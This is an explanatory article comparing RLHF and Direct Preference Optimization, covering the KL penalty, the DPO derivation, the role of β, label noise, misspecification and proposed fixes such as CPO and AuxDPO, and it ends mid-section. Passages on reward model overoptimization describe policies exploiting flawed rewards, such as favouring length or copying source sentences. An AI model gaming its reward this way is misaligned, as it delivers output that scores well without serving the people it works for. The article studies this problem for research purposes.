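# What Direct Preference Optimization optimises compared with RLHF, and whether its β controls robustness

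## How do RLHF and DPO learn from preference comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Both start with a model that already writes fluent text and train it to make preferred answers more likely. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a single loss function, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

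RLHF and DPO both contain a coefficient written β. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO already contains a form of distributionally robust optimisation (training against the worst of a set of plausible data distributions) and that β is critical to how well DPO resists noise. Judging that claim requires knowing what β multiplies in each method and which kind of noise the claim covers.

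### The basic terms

A language model receives a prompt x and writes an answer y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The probability of the whole answer, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities. This makes the model a **policy**, π, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Asked for the capital of Australia, a policy might answer "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so the formulas below use logarithms.

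The **reference model**, πref, is a fixed copy of the model that training starts from. Suppose it gave each city in the example a probability of 0.5.

A **preference pair** is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as preferred (y_w) and the other as rejected (y_l). For a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" would be y_w and "Sydney" y_l. The pair records which answer is preferred, but not by how much.

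The **Bradley–Terry model** connects such choices to scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, people pick the first 73% of the time, and if the rewards are equal, they pick it 50% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

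**KL divergence** measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. KL(π‖πref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the two Australian policies above, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the average is over the policy's own answers, estimating it normally requires sampling from the policy.

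### RLHF, step by step

The RLHF pipeline goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Its best-known version was used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The pipeline starts with a supervised stage, followed by the two stages of RLHF itself.

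In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting model is both the starting point for later training and the reference model.

Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The reward model is itself a language model whose last layer now outputs one number, r(x, y), and its loss on a pair is

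−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is logistic regression, so minimising the loss finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. When the two rewards are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's reward rises above the other's. When the rejected answer has the higher reward, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

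The last stage needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖πref).

In practice, each answer receives its score minus β log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)]. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 2.3β, which is 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 1.15 at β = 0.5. How large that penalty is in effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

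### Why RLHF penalises distance

Without the penalty, the policy that maximises the objective always gives the single highest-scoring answer. If the scores were correct, this would be repetitive but acceptable. But the reward model has learned only from answers like those the labelers compared, and strong optimisation pushes the policy toward answers that the model mistakenly scores highly.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarising policies with a range of values for β and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted they would improve. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

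Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in a setting where the true reward is known. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to its labels on pairs of answers, trained policies against those smaller models, and graded the policies with the large one. As KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the true reward first rose and then fell. Adding an explicit KL penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of true reward against KL, much as ending the training early would have done, though the researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. This suggests that staying close to the initial policy is what helps, and that the penalty is one way to keep it close.

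How far a policy can usefully move from the reference model depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards and ask how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, moving further doesn't increase the true reward, and ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by only 2.3 nats. The model is very stylised, but the formula fitted their experiments with an R² between 97% and 99%. Those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators.

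The KL penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers. In one set of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, but it does not fix how far the policy moves.

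### The DPO loss

DPO keeps the preference pairs and the reference model. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)] ),

and training minimises the average over the dataset. Set beside the reward model's loss, it has the same logistic form, with β log(π/πref) in the place where the reward stood. That quantity is the **implicit reward**, and the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is the **margin**. Why the substitution is legitimate takes a short derivation, which the next section gives.

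At each training step, DPO computes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair under both the policy and the reference model. Suppose the preferred answer has log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, and the rejected answer has −45 and −44. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, so their difference is 3. Multiplying this difference by β gives the margin. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55; with β = 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are the same, every margin is zero and every loss is log 2 for any β.

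The gradient then raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, weighted by β σ(−margin). Pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order get the most weight, and pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight, the summarising model degenerated into repeating a single word.

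DPO trains the policy without sampling text from it and without training or using a reward model. This explains much of DPO's appeal, because reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser of Stiennon and colleagues took about 320 GPU-days. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

### One letter, two jobs

In RLHF, β multiplies a KL divergence and sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. In DPO, it multiplies a log-ratio inside a logistic loss that has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing enforces it before training reaches that solution.

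Still, the two coefficients seem to have similar effects. For the implied probability of the recorded choice to reach 90%, the margin must be log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.5, training then has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by 81, relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1, it has to multiply them by about 3.5 billion, although for 200-token answers this is a shift of only about 0.11 nats per token. A larger β lets the policy fit the same labels with less movement away from the reference model, just as a larger β in RLHF discourages that movement.

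Although they push in the same direction, the RLHF penalty and the DPO loss are not the same. The penalty is an average over everything the policy might write, while the loss involves only the two answers in each pair and does not specify where the rest of the probability goes. Whether β nevertheless has the same effect in both methods is the main question about DPO's objective, and what β can do about bad data depends on the answer.

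The symbol β can be confusing because it has other meanings in this literature. Gao and colleagues use it for a constant in the curve they fit to the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues use it for the amount of noise in the labels.

### Three kinds of bad data

"Noise" and "bad data" cover three different faults, which enter training at different points.

**Reference noise**, which Wu and colleagues call pointwise noise, comes from the supervised stage. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews mixed with text that the same model had produced before any fine-tuning, then ran DPO on unaltered preference pairs. DPO therefore started from a worse model and measured its log-ratios against that model. Wu and colleagues credit β with protecting mainly against this kind of noise.

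**Reward errors** are wrong scores for some answers even when every label was recorded correctly. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had learned a bias towards length, so a policy trained on its scores can be rewarded for unnecessary length.

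The error can also begin with the labelers. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising tasks, some labelers probably treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A policy trained on 60,000 of the labelers' judgements copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The reward model had learned what the labelers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

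DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong in the same ways as one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for RLHF also describes DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

**Flipped labels** are preference pairs with the two answers swapped, so the dataset lists "Sydney" as preferred and "Canberra" as rejected. The flip rate, ε, is the share of such pairs. Wu and colleagues call flipped labels pairwise noise, and produced them by randomly swapping the answers in 10% to 40% of the pairs in a collection of dialogues between people and an AI assistant.

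A flip is a record that contradicts the choice the labeler actually made or would have made with due care. Disagreement among labelers does not measure a dataset's flip rate, because labelers can also honestly differ over answers of similar quality. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but much of the remaining disagreement may be of this honest kind. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such differences. When two answers' rewards are one unit apart, it expects 27% of choices to go to the lower-scoring answer, and training with the logistic loss on such choices produces a modest reward gap. Flips and honest differences look alike in a finished dataset, so experimenters who want a known flip rate have to add flips themselves, on top of any errors already in the data.

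## When does DPO reach the same policy as RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by solving the RLHF objective analytically, which gives a formula for the optimal policy under any reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Substituting that reward into the Bradley–Terry model produces a loss in which the policy is the only unknown.

### The best policy for a given reward

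Take one prompt x and a reward r, and suppose that π may be any probability distribution over answers. RLHF maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible answers y. Now define the policy

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

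r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and with this in place of r, the RLHF objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

Z(x) depends on the reward, β and the reference model, but not on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*.

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Because the reward multiplies the reference probability rather than replacing it, an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a very high reward to become common.

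Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but they still needed reinforcement learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible answers of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum Z(x) or sample from π* directly. PPO instead moves the policy gradually towards π*, using the scores of sampled answers.

### From the policy back to the reward

The rearranged formula expresses a reward through its own best policy, but it still contains Z(x). What rescues it is that Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, while the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels Z(x):

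r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)].

The DPO loss comes from putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the unknown π* with the model being trained, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for full rankings of several answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry.

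DPO is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of a reward, like the reward-modelling stage of RLHF, except that DPO fits only rewards of the form β log(π/πref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward is equivalent to exactly one reward of this form, the one for which Z(x) = 1, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, because such constants change neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy. The π in the fitted reward is already the best policy for that reward, so DPO needs no second stage.

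### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The table gives their reference probabilities and true rewards. It also gives the best policy and the implicit reward, β log(π*/πref), at two values of β.

| Answer | πref | Reward | π* (β = 1) | Implicit reward (β = 1) | π* (β = 0.1) | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.000000005 | −1.84 |
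| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00007 | −0.84 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.9999 | 0.16 |

The implicit rewards are shifted from the true rewards by β log Z(x), which is 1.03 at one β and 1.84 at the other. The shift is the same for all three responses, so the differences between their rewards are correct, with B 1 above A and C 1 above B at either β.

DPO works in the opposite direction, from choices to a policy. With these rewards, people choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons at those rates. If people choose one answer over another with probability p, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the margin equals log[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of the choice. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as a general lemma. The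 margins that minimise the loss are therefore 1, 1 and 2, whatever the value of β.

At β = 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the reference odds by 2.7. The odds of B against A rise from 0.6 to 1.63, and those of C against A rise from 0.4 to 2.96. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, they are 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C, the same policy as RLHF's. At β = 0.1, the same margins multiply the odds by e^10 and e^20, and DPO gives the other policy in the table.

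So with this much data, β has no effect on the reward differences DPO learns. It affects only how strongly those differences influence the policy, as it does in the RLHF objective. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the policy's average reward from 1.35 to almost 2, and its KL divergence from the reference model from 0.32 to 1.61 nats.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the common solution without mentioning rewards at all. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, then perfectly optimised RLHF and DPO both end with

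π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [πref(y_w|x)/πref(y_l|x)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

### What the equality requires

DPO and RLHF reached the same policy in the example because four conditions held: people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the policy could be any distribution, the data determined every reward difference, and both methods fully minimised their losses. These conditions fail in different ways, and some failures cause larger differences between the two policies than others.

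Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of choosing C over A to equal the log-odds of choosing C over B plus those of choosing B over A. If people choose C over B 73% of the time and B over A 73% of the time, they must choose C over A 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, they still rank the answers consistently, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with triangle-curl, which adds the log-odds around each triangle of answers and averages the squares of these sums. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds, and making the model larger does not remove a nonzero triangle-curl.

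If the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, RLHF is affected as well as DPO, because its reward model also gives each answer a single score. If the other assumptions hold, both methods fit the same imperfect scores to the same comparisons and reach the same optimal policy for those scores. Bradley–Terry is needed for that policy to be optimal for people's true reward, but the two methods can match without it.

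Whether the two methods match depends more on which policies the model can represent. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls the idea that π can be any distribution a strong and unrealistic "all-policy" assumption. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every distribution. RLHF's reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) explains that RLHF searches one class of functions for a reward and another for a policy, whereas DPO searches only the class of policies. When π* is out of reach, RLHF minimises KL(π‖π*), which is an average over the policy's own answers. DPO instead fits the policy that best predicts the choices in the dataset, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the result then depends on how often each pair appears there. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained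 LLM Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods over a limited range of policies, but for the learned reward, not the true one.

DPO and RLHF are only guaranteed to reach the same policy if the comparisons link all the answers, directly or through other answers. In the example, comparing A with B and B with C would have been enough, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. If C had never appeared in a comparison, DPO would have fixed the odds of B against A but left the probability of C undetermined. RLHF would have used whatever score its reward model gave C, so the two methods need not have given C the same probability.

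The data must also show how often people choose each answer. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. One vote for B is not evidence that everyone prefers B, but if it is the only label on the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of B grows, and has no minimum at any finite margin. A reward model's loss on that label behaves the same way. How β affects where training ends up with such limited data is a separate question.

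Fully minimising the DPO loss is a demanding condition when β is small, because the loss curve can look flat while the policy is still some way from π*. Suppose DPO gives B a margin of 1.1 over A instead of the correct 1. The average loss on that pair is only about 0.001 above its minimum. At β = 1, the policy's odds of B over A are about 10% too high, but at β = 0.1 they are about 2.7 times what they should be.

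The equality describes a limit, and the chat models that Chen and colleagues tested were far from it. They measured how often a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, which they call its ranking accuracy. They also used raters' votes to calculate the accuracy that perfect optimisation would produce. Four publicly available chat models, two of them trained with DPO, scored between 40% and 42%, while perfect optimisation would have given between 93% and 99%, taking the median over a range of β. Adjusting for answer length raised the models' scores only to 53% or 54%. The comparison used a validation set, and the training data of many such models are undocumented, so the gap probably reflects poor generalisation as well as incomplete optimisation.

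*Beyond RLHF* questions whether the RLHF optimum is worth reaching. A regulariser should matter less as data accumulate, but at any fixed β the policy remains tied to the reference model however much data there are. Letting β approach zero instead makes π* put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, which is undesirable in a language model.

### Does the optimum have to favour the preferred answer?

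Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose a further condition based on that tie to the reference model. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (ICML 2026), they argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum itself favours the answer that people prefer.

Their argument uses the policy's log-odds on a pair, δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy is more likely to give the preferred answer. If δref is the reference model's log-odds and Δr is the true reward gap, the closed-form optimum has

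δ* = δref + Δr/β.

The optimal RLHF policy favours the preferred answer only if δref > −Δr/β, where δref is the reference model's log-probability margin for the preferred answer over the rejected one and Δr is the corresponding reward margin. A reference model that strongly favours the rejected answer violates this inequality. The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the inequality holds for every pair in the dataset.

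A single pair of answers shows that the condition can fail. Suppose the reference log-odds are −5, so the reference model is 148 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. Let the reward gap be 0.2 and β be 0.1. RLHF adds 0.2/0.1 = 2 to the log-odds, so its optimum is δ* = −3. The optimal policy still gives the rejected answer 20 times as often as the preferred one.

DPO reaches the RLHF optimum on this pair even though the condition fails. With a reward gap of 0.2, people choose the higher-reward answer 55% of the time. Given many labels at that rate, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2. The margin is β(δ − δref), or 0.1 × (δ + 5), which equals 0.2 when δ = −3. If the reference log-odds were +5 instead of −5, both methods would reach +7.

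Yang and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, writing that the algebraic substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ*. They argue that the methods still differ because the loss on a pair keeps falling as δ rises, which puts DPO's optimum at infinity while RLHF's is finite. To prove this, they raise δ slightly above the RLHF optimum and show that the loss falls. In the example, moving δ from −3 to −2 reduces the loss on a label that favours y_w from 0.598 to 0.554. But 45% of the labels favour the other answer, and the loss on each of those rises from 0.798 to 0.854, so the average loss over all labels rises slightly, from 0.688 to 0.689.

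The proof therefore works only if all the labels on the pair favour the same response. With such one-sided labels, it works whether or not the proposed condition holds, because the loss depends on the margin and not on δref itself. A reference log-odds of +5 would produce the same fall in the loss. The comparison is also uneven, because RLHF gets the true reward and DPO gets only the one-sided labels. If a reward model were trained on those labels to the minimum of its loss, its reward gap would be infinite too, and so the RLHF optimum would also go to infinity. One-sided labels are a common problem, but they don't make the sign of δ* a condition for equivalence.

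### Weak gradients and misleading losses

The paper's claims about training speed are better supported. The logistic factor in the gradient's weight, σ(−margin), starts at 0.5 for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks it, and falls as the margin grows. With β = 0.1 and δref = −5, the factor has dropped only to 0.38 by the time the two answers are equally likely. With δref = −47, it has dropped to 0.009, and further progress is very slow.

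If people are nearly evenly split between y_w and y_l, DPO should stop well before it gives the two answers even odds, because RLHF would stop there too. If nearly everyone prefers y_w, the optimum may lie far beyond even odds, and weak gradients can leave DPO short of it. That shortfall comes from failing to minimise the loss in practice, rather than from a difference in objective. Chen and colleagues similarly found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers, and they proved that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be very hard to correct.

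Yang and colleagues are also right that a falling DPO loss can mislead. The loss on a pair falls as soon as the policy gives the preferred answer better odds against the rejected one than the reference model did, even if the rejected answer remains far more likely. Wills and colleagues make the same point, and add that both answers can lose probability while their ratio shifts towards the preferred one. But the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected answer in these cases, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix, where they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

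They write that with RLHF one can see the problem and fix it by changing β or improving the reward model, while DPO fails silently. This seems overstated. DPO computes the log-probabilities of both answers at every step, so anyone can track δ during training. Changing β also works in DPO. In the example, any β below 0.04 makes the optimum of both methods favour the preferred answer.

The inequality gives the condition under which the optimum that DPO and RLHF share will rank a pair as people do. Yang and colleagues report that it fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the rewards are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Δr/β averaged only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02, and at that gap people would choose the better answer just 50.5% of the time.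 These corrections are also small compared with the reference log-odds, which had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the inequality in effect fails whenever the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Length affects that too, since a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that preferred answers tend to be longer.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

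To make the policy rank pairs as people do, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective: γ times the policy's average log-odds on the pairs in the dataset. From this they derive Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), whose loss on a pair is

−log σ( β(δ − δref) − m ), with m = γ[1/πref(y_w|x) + 1/πref(y_l|x)].

Setting γ to zero gives DPO. In the exact derivation, m contains the unknown optimal policy, which Yang and colleagues replace with the reference model πref to keep m fixed during training.

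With plentiful two-sided labels, this loss is minimised at δref + Δr/β + m/β, which is m/β above the RLHF optimum. In the example, the log-odds become positive only if m exceeds 0.3. CPO thus corrects the ranking by moving the policy away from the optimum that standard RLHF and DPO share, not by repairing a broken equivalence between them.

Taken literally, the formula for m also uses the reciprocal of an answer's probability, which is tiny for an answer of ordinary length. At a log-probability of −42, the reciprocal is more than 10^18. Every pair would then get the maximum gradient weight, and m would no longer distinguish hard pairs from easy ones. The best value of γ in the paper's tests was 0.25, which suggests that the implementation scales the probabilities in some way.

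CPO scored higher than DPO when Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had language models judge the results. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, it was 32.6%, compared with 28.9%.

The gap was much wider with a poor reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs, with their labels unchanged. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that an added margin helps against reference noise. It can't show that DPO departed from RLHF, because the experiments included no policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model.

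Replacing every negative δref with zero should fix DPO if its only problem is that a negative δref sets too low a target. Yang and colleagues tried this and got a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's advantage over this fix must come from the extra margin.

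## What does DPO optimise when the model cannot express the true reward?

The match between DPO and RLHF assumed that the policy could be any distribution over answers. In a real network, all answers share one set of parameters, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others. **Misspecification** means that no setting of those parameters produces the true reward or the ideal policy.

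When the model cannot express the true reward, DPO is misspecified, and neither more data nor cleaner labels fix that. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee work out which policy DPO learns in this case, given unlimited correct labels.

### A projection weighted by the data

Suppose people choose B over A with probability p, and the policy's implicit reward predicts probability q. The average DPO loss on that pair is

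−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy of people's choices and KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. If p is 0.73 and q is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, of which 0.58 is entropy and 0.11 is divergence. Training can remove only the 0.11.

Adding up all the pairs gives Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues. DPO finds the implicit reward r that minimises

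Σ n(x, y, y′) KL( p\*(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ p_r(y ≻ y′ | x) ),

where n counts how often the data compare the two answers, p\* is the true choice probability and p_r is the one that r predicts. The search covers only the implicit rewards of policies that the network can express. Gopalan and colleagues call this a projection, because DPO replaces the true reward with the nearest expressible one.

If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. If it can't, reducing the error on one pair can increase the error on another, and which pair DPO fits more closely depends on the counts.

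### Three answers and one parameter

The paper's example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so answer 2 is best. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising θ favours answer 1 over answer 2, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ makes answers 1 and 2 both more likely than answer 3.

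The implicit rewards of answers 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Matching the true gap between answers 1 and 3, which is 1, requires βθ = 1. The gap between answers 2 and 3 requires βθ = −2, and the gap between answers 2 and 1 requires βθ = −0.5, so no single value of βθ matches all three gaps.

Now suppose that almost all the data compare answers 1 and 3. DPO sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 0.2 when β = 5. The probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.94. Answer 2, the best answer, is now the least likely, even though every label follows people's true preferences.

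RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the expected reward in this way, whatever the policy class. The reference model is one of the candidates and its KL penalty is zero, so a policy with a lower expected reward and a positive penalty can't maximise the objective.

In the example, a small change in θ alters the expected reward by (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 per unit, because it moves probability between answers 1 and 2 and leaves answer 3 almost alone. The KL divergence is about θ²/3. RLHF therefore maximises roughly

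−θ/3 − βθ²/3,

and the maximum is at θ = −1/(2β). At β = 5 this is −0.1, with an expected reward of about 2.03. (Solving the objective exactly gives −0.11 and 2.04.) Gopalan and colleagues derive the general version of this formula and show that it has the form of a natural policy gradient step, which scales a gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the distribution.

The RLHF formula no longer contains the reward of answer 3, because θ barely affects that answer's probability. But DPO set θ almost entirely from comparisons with answer 3. RLHF chooses θ according to how reward changes in the directions the policy can move, while DPO fits θ to best predict the recorded choices.

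Solving the same example at other values of β shows what the coefficient can do about the problem.

| β | θ under DPO | Expected reward under DPO | θ under RLHF | Expected reward under RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.94 | −0.11 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.85 | −1.0 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.00 | −20 | 3.00 |

β changes how far each method moves the policy, but not the direction. At β = 0.1, DPO gives answer 1 nearly every time and RLHF gives answer 2. A large β does limit the damage, but only by holding the policy near the reference model, and it limits what RLHF can gain by the same means.

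### How much the mix of comparisons matters

In this example, DPO can move the wrong way even when comparisons of answers 1 and 3 don't make up almost all of the data. They only need to be more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, whatever the value of β. Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs. DPO ended at θ = 0.40, and the expected reward fell to about 1.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, it ended at θ = −0.43, and the expected reward rose to 2.17.

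Poor coverage can't explain the failure, because the reference model gives every answer a probability of one third and the data include all three pairs. Balancing the data doesn't reliably fix it. Suppose the reference model has θ = 2, which gives answer 1 87% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons. At β = 1, DPO lowers θ to 1.57 and the expected reward from 1.90 to 1.87, because most of the probability that answer 1 loses goes to answer 3, the worst one. Choosing proportions that are safe for a given policy class would require already knowing the true reward.

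The general theory assumes a large β. The three-answer policy doesn't need this assumption because its margins are exactly proportional to θ, so DPO's error appears at any β. The reported values of θ are for β = 1. In a neural network, log-probabilities are a nonlinear function of the parameters, and Gopalan and colleagues use a linear approximation around the reference model. Slides for *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describe the set of expressible rewards as stretching and straightening as β grows. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/β. It is an empirical question whether a network trained at DPO's default β of 0.1 stays close enough to the reference model for the approximation to hold.

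It is also unclear how badly misspecified large networks are. Yang and colleagues expect only a small gap in expressiveness when a network has many more parameters than it needs. But they define that gap over the pairs in the dataset, and a network with 8 billion parameters can probably fit a few hundred thousand comparisons very closely. Gopalan and colleagues count every possible answer to every prompt, and these answers far outnumber the parameters. Both could be right, because a network might match all its training comparisons and still have a distorted implicit reward elsewhere. Counting parameters shows that most rewards are inexpressible, but it doesn't show that the true reward is far from the nearest expressible one.

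### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a number δ to the implicit reward of each answer. The margin on a pair becomes the usual DPO margin plus δ(y_w) − δ(y_l), and training adjusts the δs together with the policy.

Without a constraint, the δs could fit every label with no change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only δs that wouldn't change RLHF's solution if added to the reward. Near the reference model, this means that the average of δ(y) ∇log πref(y|x) over the reference model's answers must be zero.

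In the three-answer example the condition reduces to δ₁ = δ₂, because θ only trades answer 1 against answer 2. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

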